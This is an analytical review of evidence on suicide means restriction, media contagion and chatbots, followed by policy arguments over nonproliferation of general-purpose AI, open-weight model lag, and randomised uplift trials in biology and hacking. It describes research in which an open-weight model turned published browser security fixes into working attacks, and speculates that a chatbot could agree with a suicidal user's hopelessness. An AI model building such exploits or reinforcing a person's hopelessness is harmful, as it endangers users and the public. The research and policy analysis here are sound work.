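Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes*, compared deaths in England and Wales after the change with a projection from the trend between 1993 and September 1998. This design, an interrupted time series, allows for a rise or fall that was already under way, which a plain before-and-after comparison doesn't. They estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter from suicide or undetermined intent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 25. That is a 43 per cent reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over 11¼ years.

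An earlier study by Morgan and colleagues (2007), covering the six years on either side of the rule, found little evidence that smaller packs had reduced deaths. Average annual deaths fell from 212 to 154, as Buckley and Gunnell (2007) note in a commentary, but deaths from other kinds of poisoning were also falling.

Hawton and colleagues adjusted for deaths from other drugs to answer that objection, and their estimate hardly changed. But when they moved the starting date back to January 1998, when smaller packs began to reach the shops, they still found an overall reduction but no sudden drop. The 43 per cent figure also assumes that a trend of less than six years would have continued for another eleven. On the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have risen further, the reduction was 35 per cent. Studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. The rule probably saved lives in England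 and Wales, but how many is uncertain.

If the 1998 restriction saved lives, it did so without stopping overdoses. Hawton and colleagues report no decline in non-fatal overdoses of the drug at hospitals in England, though an earlier study by the same group found that the overdoses became smaller. People who overdose on impulse tend to take what is already in the house, and after 1998 there was less of the drug there. The evidence on hospital cases conflicts, however. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review in which five of six studies found that admissions fell by 11 to 31 per cent.

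Smaller packs don't address the reasons for the crisis. Researchers who linked hospital and death records in New South Wales, Australia, supported smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses. They thought the packs were unlikely to prevent repeated overdoses and recommended better aftercare for those.

### Pesticide bans

Pesticide poisoning accounts for 14 to 20 per cent of suicides worldwide, as Gunnell, Knipe and colleagues (2017) note in *Prevention of suicide with regulations aimed at restricting access*. They reviewed 27 studies of regulation in 16 countries. Rubbo and colleagues, who updated the review, report that pesticide suicides fell in most of those countries. Total suicides fell in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Colombia, held steady in India, and followed no consistent pattern in richer countries. Only five of the 27 studies properly allowed for earlier trends.

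The newer evidence is stronger. Rubbo and colleagues found nine studies published since 2017, all from Asia, and six of them accounted for earlier trends. Pesticide suicides fell in every one. The results below come from their review, but the studies used different methods and baselines.

| Place and end of study period | Change in pesticide suicides | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2015 | −50% | −21% |
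| Bangladesh, 2014 | −65% | −25% |
| China, 2018 | −60.5% | −45% |
| India, 2014–15 | −37% | −10% |
| Kerala (Indian state), 2015 | −48% | +3% |
| Taiwan, 2020 | −44% | −7% |

The bans cannot explain all of the Chinese result. Pesticides accounted for at most about half of suicides in the poorer countries that Rubbo and colleagues reviewed, so a 60 per cent fall in pesticide deaths could lower the total by about 30 per cent, not 45. Something else must also have been reducing suicide, and pesticide deaths in China's most urbanised areas were already declining before the bans. In Kerala, by contrast, a large fall in pesticide deaths brought no fall in total suicides.

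Sri Lanka, which has the longest record of such bans, banned one pesticide after another as each became common in self-poisoning, and its overall suicide rate has fallen by 70 per cent since 1995. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate of 93,000 lives saved, mostly by these bans. Taiwan banned many pesticides in the 1980s and 1990s but left on sale one that accounted for about four in ten pesticide suicides before it was banned in 2018. Pesticide suicides in Taiwan fell by 67 per cent between 1987 and 2010, according to Lim and colleagues, but the overall suicide rate was higher in 2010 than in 1987.

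Several countries tried licences, which let trained or registered users keep buying a pesticide. Lim and colleagues found that bans reduced pesticide suicides more often than licences did. Steeg and colleagues discuss a review of measures that made pesticides harder to get without banning them. The only adequately large study in that review found no reduction in self-poisoning.

Steeg and colleagues assessed 20 reviews of means restriction, covering 179 studies, and rated 12 of the reviews "critically low" in quality. They rated Rubbo's review high, and the case for pesticide bans is among the strongest in the field. Fewer people die when a government can remove from the market a common and highly lethal product that people use for suicide.

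### A suicide manual and the spread of new methods

In the early 1990s a book of instructions for suicide became an American bestseller. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) found that deaths in New York City by a method the book recommended rose substantially in the year after publication. Neither suicides by other methods nor the overall suicide rate changed significantly.

The simplest reading is that some readers who would have died by suicide anyway followed the book's advice, which changed their method but not the total number of deaths. But a change that is not statistically significant may still be real, and one year of data from one city gives researchers little chance of detecting a small increase in the total. New York's figures also cannot show whether any particular reader would otherwise have survived.

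*Suicide epidemics* covers three other periods in which a new suicide method spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. It gives separate figures for men and women in each period, and the overall suicide rate rose in five of these six series. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, suicides by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000 while all other suicides fell by only 0.9, so most of the deaths by the new method appear to be additional. Knowledge of the method was spreading in these periods, but access to the means may also have grown, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

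Researchers in Germany tried to link a similar change there to the internet. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* covers 2007 to 2015, when deaths by one method that people could read about online almost tripled. The long decline in the country's overall suicide rate had stalled. The timing is consistent with online information having caused deaths, but the researchers also mention the 2008 financial crisis as a possible contributor.

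A new suicide method raises the total number of deaths when the people who use it would not otherwise have made an attempt, or would probably have survived one by another method. If not, the total stays much the same. This is substitution again, but toward a new method rather than away from a restricted one. The outcomes in New York and interwar England may have differed because of what the people who used the new method would have done without it.

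### Websites, search engines and television

By the 2000s, people could find information about suicide methods online without buying a book. In *Suicide and the internet*, Biddle, Donovan and colleagues (2008) studied what a person in distress would find, since no one knew how easy it was to reach suicide sites or what they contained. In May 2007 they searched for information about methods as an ordinary person would, because most people type a few words and rarely look past the first page of results. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality*, a 2011 review, reports that sites promoting suicide often ranked high in search results.

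Biddle's team doubted that taking pages down would achieve much. Others could easily get round the removal of detailed descriptions, according to the University of Bristol's summary of the study. The researchers suggested instead that internet companies help prevention sites appear first when someone searches for a method.

The internet also helps some of the people who search it. *The Power of the Web* (Daine, Hawton and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on young people and found that those who self-harm or feel suicidal often go online. According to the summary in *Google Searches and Suicide Rates in Spain, 2004-2013*, some found support there, while others encountered bullying or information about methods. Later research, described in the University of Bristol's *Priorities for suicide prevention*, also concluded that online information can raise or lower a person's risk, and many participants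 were dissatisfied with the formal help they found online.

None of this shows how often the internet causes a death. The Spanish paper mentions nine studies, most of which support a link between suicide-related searches and suicide rates. But despair leads people to search, so the two would rise and fall together even if searching did no harm. As late as 2014, *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* noted that no randomised trial or large study following people over time had allowed a causal conclusion.

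The evidence on television is older. It is also somewhat better, because a broadcast has a date and researchers can count the suicides that follow it. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) found that teenage suicides rose by 6.87 per cent after such stories and adult suicides by 0.45 per cent. The more networks carried a story, the larger the rise. General features about suicide had as much effect as reports of a particular death. The researchers tested six other explanations and still thought imitation was the most likely.

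Fiction may have a similar effect. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) counted suicide attempts among teenagers in greater New York in the two weeks before and after each of four films. The average number of attempts rose from 14 to 22, and deaths exceeded the predicted number after three of the films. Four broadcasts in one season are a small sample, but the rise in attempts means that more young people harmed themselves, not only that they chose a different method.

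Researchers have also proposed that stories of people who come through a crisis can lower suicide risk. They call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gives up a plan to die when three boys remind him of another way out. It is one reason guidelines for journalists encourage stories about coping and recovery.

### What carries over to a chatbot

A general-purpose AI system can supply information, as the manual did, and can also respond to the person asking. The older evidence is mainly about the effects of supplying information.

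Evidence from before AI suggests that a chatbot that gave out details of suicide methods would at least change how some people die, and would increase the number of deaths if it steered them towards more lethal methods than they would otherwise have used. The evidence also gives more reason to worry about teenagers than about adults.

The likely benefit of a refusal is harder to judge. Means restriction works best when the substitutes are less dangerous or harder to reach, and *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* warns planners to look out for alternatives that are equally accessible and acceptable. For information, a web search usually provides such an alternative. If everyone in crisis kept looking until they found an answer, refusing them would achieve almost nothing. The smaller painkiller packs are a reason to expect more than that, because they probably saved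 lives even though anyone could get round the limit. However, the packs also reduced the amount of a drug in people's homes, which a refusal does not do.

Biddle's advice about search rankings applies more directly to chatbots. A search engine can rank a prevention site above a harmful one, but the user still sees both. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so its developer has more control over whether a person in crisis sees an offer of help first.

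This record gives no basis for predicting how a conversation with a chatbot affects someone at risk of suicide. A book or a film is the same for everyone and cannot respond to signs that a reader or viewer is in danger. A chatbot might keep someone talking until the worst has passed, or it might agree with their hopelessness for hours. The natural experiments with gas, tablets and pesticides did not test either possibility. The closest evidence, from television, suggests that some stories do harm and others help.

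National statistics may not soon show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. England and Wales recorded 4,682 suicides in 2009, according to Lim and colleagues. If chatbots changed a total of that size by 1 per cent, the difference would be about 47 deaths a year, while chance alone typically moves such a count by about 70. The change in domestic gas supply had a visible effect on the national figures because gas poisoning had accounted for 40 per cent of all suicides and then almost vanished.

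## Arguments about what makes general-purpose AI different

People who think general-purpose AI needs unusual controls point to several features. Using it requires no scarce material, and copying it costs almost nothing. One system can serve many harmful purposes. It can fit its advice to the user, influence what the user wants and, when it works as an agent, carry out a task itself. The first two features are not new, since encryption software and bomb-making manuals shared them. The ability to carry out tasks is the clearest difference from earlier technologies. AI offered as an online service is also easier to control, because the company running it can see what people do with it and stop them.

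### Scarce materials and the nuclear analogy

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should treat the two alike. Few companies can make these chips, which are physical objects, and the paper reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. Under the proposal, sellers would need a licence and would have to report every resale. Inspectors would check that chips were still where their owners said, and chips could shut themselves down if taken to a country where they weren't allowed.

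In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) doubt that chips are scarce enough for a non-proliferation approach to AI. One Taiwanese company dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But reports describe large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

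A bigger problem is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level falls quickly. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with enough land a suspect. *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Chip controls can therefore affect who builds the leading models, but they cannot keep a particular dangerous capability scarce for long.

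Scholars have debated how far the nuclear comparison holds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works regularly mention the same differences: AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead its development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Some of them support controls on chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

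Hatz still finds the analogy useful. Researchers can use the vocabulary of deterrence theory to describe rivalry between states, and they can treat failed plans as warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Serious discussion of such a plan also makes it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI. This defence is weak in one respect, because if policies count as lessons whether or not they suit AI, nothing could count against the analogy. Hatz also excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI, so the 43 included works probably over-represent people who found the comparison helpful.

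Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. This is true of national power but less true of misuse, because a novice attempting a particular attack needs a system capable enough to help them complete it, and a less capable one may be useless.

### Copying and generality

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) observes that AI models cost little to spread once someone releases the weights. A copied model can also do some of the work that a copied manual can only describe.

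That work is getting cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that one long run cost roughly $85 with two closed models from Anthropic. At advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

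A model is easy to copy only if its weights are published. Someone who wants a copy of a closed model has to steal it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues also ask for much better security at AI companies.

A regulator who restricts a poison knows which harm to look for. The harms of a general-purpose model are harder to predict, because training it to write better software may also make it better at breaking into computers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treats this as the main reason to consider AI abnormal, writing that cars changed the world but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as the claim that new capabilities emerge that even the developers did not anticipate.

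Unforeseen capabilities are a good reason to test models before release, but a weaker reason to restrict a whole model, because the restriction also affects everyone who uses it for ordinary work. Horowitz and Kahn observe that training more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. Even if one model can help with many harms, each harm still depends on other things. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and a fraud requires a victim who will pay and a way to move the money. Governments can make each of these harder to obtain, whatever software the offender used.

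### Advice, influence and action

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can tell a user why an attempt failed. This matters most for weak tacit knowledge, the tricks that experts could write down but seldom do.

Tutors and consultants have always given tailored advice, and Makrehchi sees personal AI assistants as continuing a trend that began with the personal computer. But the advice no longer has to come from a person. If a stranger asks a chemist for help with a poisoning, the chemist may refuse, ask questions or call the police, while an open-weight model without its safeguards will do none of these. Randomised trials can test how much tailored advice improves people's performance.

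A chatbot's influence on its users is harder to compare with that of older technology. It replies to what users write and may agree with them, flatter them or argue with them for weeks. Books, cult leaders and online forums also influence people, and some forums are far crueller than chatbots. But other forum members may object or notice that someone is in trouble, whereas no one else sees a private chatbot conversation unless the provider monitors it.

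Earlier debates about dual-use technologies were mostly about whether a tool helped users achieve purposes they already had. A conversation with a chatbot can also create, strengthen or weaken a user's purpose.

Written instructions need a person to follow them, whereas an AI agent can carry out the steps itself. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August. The researchers gave the model security fixes that the maker of a web browser had published but not yet delivered to its users. The model worked out from the fixes how to attack computers that still lacked them, and succeeded against six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers knew what to ask for, so the experiment does not prove that a beginner could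 do the same, but the model did the hard technical work.

AISI's simulated attacks are longer. One has 32 steps across a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far through it as a leading closed model from less than seven months earlier. The simulated networks have no staff trying to expel the intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results are little evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended target. The simulations also test only work done on a computer. An agent can plan a laboratory experiment, but a person or a machine still has to handle the samples.

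### What a provider can see and stop

Once a book is on sale, its publisher cannot know what readers do with it or take back a paragraph that turns out to be dangerous. The provider of an online AI service can do both, and can also refuse requests or ban accounts. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these powers.

Providers of general-purpose AI can monitor conversations and control how the AI replies. This is an advantage over every earlier way of spreading dangerous information, but it reduces users' privacy. It works against a determined attacker only while other tools are clearly worse. It can help someone in crisis because the provider can notice signs of danger and change the reply.

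### A simple model of deliberate harm to others

A short calculation shows why people who agree about these differences can still disagree about what to do. It is an illustration rather than an established method, and all the numbers are invented. The expected harm to others in a year is:

people with access × share with intent × chance of success × severity

| | Mass attack | Common fraud |
|---|---|---|
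| People with access | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share who intend it and try | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Number who try | 10 | 100,000 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Severity of each success | 100,000 deaths | $20,000 stolen |
| Expected harm per year | 100 deaths | $1 billion |

If AI tripled the chance of success in the mass attack, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 300 a year. But the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years would rise only from about 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Ten years without one would be the most likely outcome either way, so nobody could use that record to determine whether the danger had tripled.

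Half of the fraudsters, by contrast, already succeed, so AI could at most double that share. It can do more damage by letting each fraudster reach more victims. If the average amount each successful one takes doubles to $40,000, total losses also double, to $2 billion, and an increase that large should show up in crime figures fairly soon.

Limiting access probably reduces risk by less than it reduces the number of users. If a strict identity check shut out 900 million of a billion users, but eight of ten would-be attackers lied their way through or switched to an open-weight model, the risk of a mass attack would fall by only a fifth. Better defences, such as vaccines or faster software updates, reduce an attack's chance of success or its severity, and they also work against attackers who never use AI.

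The mass-attack estimate is also extremely sensitive to two numbers that nobody knows well, the share with intent and the chance of success. If each could be ten times higher or lower, expected deaths could be anywhere from one to 10,000 a year. The calculation also treats the factors as independent, although more people may try an attack if a tool makes it easier. It leaves out harm that users cause through recklessness or delusion.

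### Harm to the user

Far more people think about harming themselves than about killing strangers, and many of them already have the means at home, so they seldom lack the capability. Details about methods still matter, but the older evidence on suicide makes it reasonable to infer that influence, encouragement and missed chances to help matter more. No study has tested this comparison directly.

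Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million of a billion users talk to a chatbot during a suicidal crisis in a given year. If those conversations raise the average risk of death by one in 10,000, a thousand more people die, and if they lower it by that much, a thousand fewer do. Neither outcome involves anyone becoming more capable of anything. An effect too small to notice in any single conversation could therefore matter more than all the details about suicide methods that the system refuses to give.

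A response that is appropriate for a fraudster may be wrong for a person in distress. Closing a fraudster's account prevents some fraud, but closing the account of someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan may end the only conversation in which they had mentioned it.

Bad medical advice fits the framework for deliberate harm even less well, because the user wants to get better and the danger comes from trusting a wrong answer. Tests of whether people can misuse an AI model would not detect that danger.

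### Nonproliferation, resilience and the adaptation buffer

Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. They argue that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more but the damage stays local, they consider restriction debatable. If it helps attackers more and the damage could become catastrophic, they think governments should limit its spread. They call for controlling chips, protecting model weights from theft, and having companies build safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

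They argue that biology and critical infrastructure both favour attackers. A pathogen multiplies by itself, while a cure takes a long time to develop. Power and water companies may run old software for years because they cannot shut down to update it or because its maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to fix them all. The infrastructure argument is more convincing because it describes existing systems and matches what Ament and colleagues found with a browser, which gets updates far more often.

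The paper's argument about biology relies partly on the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which it describes as having limited expertise, and it suggests that a similar group with AI could do far more harm. This description understates the cult's money and expertise, and if its biological attacks failed because it lacked a dangerous strain, better advice might not have been enough. The paper's stronger evidence is that some models without biological safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests, although a written test measures only part of what an attacker needs.

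The paper's argument, by its own rule, does not cover most of the harm that chatbots might do. Fraud and self-harm cause local damage, however common they are, so they belong to the category that Hendrycks and colleagues leave open to debate.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can help attackers but reject nonproliferation as the main response. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Keeping a capability from everyone would eventually require licences for new models and limits on open-weight releases, and each new technology could bring the same demands. If society relied mainly on these controls, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make them ineffective, and no other defences would be ready.

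Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the effort on resilience rather than on restricting AI. Schools, hospitals and power companies could get AI-assisted security testing, and governments could pay outside experts to report flaws in other products as well as those of technology companies. Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous biological materials. They do not oppose every restriction. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

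Their plan's weak point is that resilience takes money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and they say themselves that the US government has been poor at all of these. Restricting a few companies is easier, so a plan that works only if governments become more competent may achieve less than a cruder measure they can adopt now.

Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that the economic effects of AI have so far looked ordinary, but disagrees that its risks do. In an April column, Thompson (2026) described a turn from speed to caution after Anthropic judged its newest model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for general release. In the May essay, Thompson adds that AI systems may start to improve themselves, citing a prediction by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a 60 per cent chance that this happens by 2028. If it does, capabilities could appear faster than any legislature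 could respond, which is the best reason for acting before harm has occurred. However, Thompson does not define the restrictions this would justify, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the drawbacks of restrictions depend on the details.

Toner takes a position between these. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attempt massively harmful attacks, that some will try, and that society is not ready. But she doesn't think governments should try to restrict access indefinitely, because as a given capability gets cheaper, the controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She wants governments to treat the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability spreads, as a deadline.

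Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting before they openly release a model that matches the frontier, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner. Governments could use that time to help infrastructure companies rework their security, to stockpile protective equipment and to speed up the detection of outbreaks. Toner cautions that these are examples from someone who is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity.

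Toner also admits the strategy may fail. Several new threats could arrive at once, or the necessary changes could take too long. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. The argument covers only misuse by people, not the danger of humans losing control of AI.

Supporters and critics of nonproliferation disagree less in practice than those labels suggest. Toner finds that many supporters, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start, which she also favours. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some measures that would gain time. The remaining dispute is over how much time such measures gain and whether anyone would use it well.

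### How far open models trail the frontier

The case against nonproliferation assumes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. Several groups have measured the lag by finding the first closed model that matched a later open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index of general ability, as does Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI measures skill at cyberattacks, as does Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

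| Source | Ability measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model | 64 days when its weights came out |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
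| *How far behind are open models?* | General, secret tests | 8–10 months |

All the estimates are under a year, so the premise holds. The shortest ones probably understate how far open models lag. The larger gap on secret tests suggests that some developers tune their models to questions they have seen. Raschka's estimate of 64 days is also for a single, unusually strong release, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind.

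How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and a newer one, from February 2026, in cyberattacks. An evaluation published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts at one set of attacks, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. An open model may come close to the frontier on a broad index while lacking the skill an attacker needs, or may have that skill while trailing on the index.

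These comparisons count from the date a closed model becomes public. Companies often have stronger models in private, and defenders who get early access to one have longer to prepare. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which came out in August, could also build complete attacks by itself and had weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues write for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in stressing the danger of an open rival. Still, their account is the best example so far of people using an adaptation buffer. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to repair it and deliver the repair to users.

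Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the gap had broadly held while open models had become better at cyberattacks. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June, although neither completed the hardest network.

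If the lag shrank to a few weeks, refusals by closed providers would hardly slow a competent attacker. Defenders would have to do most of their work before a capability appeared, relying on forecasts and early access. Such a short lag would therefore weaken both the remedy Kapoor and Narayanan propose and the one they reject, because hospitals cannot rebuild their computer systems in a month. The Next Web reports a version of this dispute in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says that defences built with open models can stop millions of attacks. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week.

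If the lag grew to two years, a delay would give enough time to replace old equipment or build up medical stocks, and the argument for holding back the most dangerous open releases would be stronger. The disadvantages would grow too, because hospitals and others who need to run models on their own computers would have weaker tools for those two years.

The length of the lag depends partly on whether a small number of companies keep publishing their best weights and whether governments let them. Mozilla, which supports open models, reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

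The lag of open models behind the frontier matters much less for harm to the user. A model does not need to be near the frontier to agree with someone that their situation is hopeless, or to suggest calling a friend. Most people in distress will use whatever chatbot is already on their phone rather than download weights and remove the safeguards, so the provider of a popular service could still affect what happens to them even if open models caught up.

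## Randomised trials of what AI adds

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI improves a person's chance of completing tasks relevant to misuse. In biology, AI has greatly improved people's answers to written questions, but its benefits in the laboratory have been small and uncertain. In hacking, chatbots from 2025 helped little, while agents from 2026 helped a great deal. Other trials have tested how chatbots affect users' mood and behaviour, but none has measured an effect on suicide.

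### How an uplift trial works

People who choose to use AI may be better with computers or more determined than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of AI. In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to AI at random. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to AI.

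The control group gets the internet because a would-be attacker without AI would use it. Careful researchers also publish which main outcome they will measure before the trial starts, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards, and they don't let graders know which participants had AI.

Trials of hard tasks need many participants because few people succeed, so chance can hide a real effect. If 5 of 76 people finish a task without AI, and AI truly doubles the chance of success, an equal group with AI should produce about 10 successes. But luck could easily make that 7 or 13, and the control group's 5 could as easily have been 3 or 7. Researchers therefore report a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval runs from a large loss to a large gain, the trial cannot establish whether AI helps, hinders or makes no difference.

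### The wet-lab trial of 2025

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, or "wet lab", took place near Boston between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

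All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. With no teacher or written protocol, they had to work out what to do and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results.

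The five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76 per cent of the time.

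So few people finished that the main result provides little evidence about small or moderate effects. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates for each task:

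| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest difference was in growing cells, and even that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80 against 63 per cent) and statistically significant. That comparison is less trustworthy because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in.

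Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86 per cent.

The clearest sign of a benefit came from partial progress. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent for each of the four tasks. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. An attacker who gets further without finishing has not made a weapon, but one with more than eight weeks might finish.

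Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The researchers had expected a much larger effect. They planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the completion rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

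The work was easier than a real attack would be, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or join the tasks into one project. Other features of the design may have hidden what AI could do. For instance, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

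*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten novices tried to get bacteria to make a protein, a routine biotechnology exercise. Those with ChatGPT did somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, which a trial of ten people can hardly rule out. For example, if a trial put five people in each group, and four succeeded with AI but only one without, luck alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to AI about one time in ten.

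### Biology at a computer

AI helped novices far more when the task was to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The gain is large, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They were also overconfident, and were right about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely certain.

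The novices with AI also outscored the experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests with results from experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not mean that a novice with a chatbot knows as much as a virologist.

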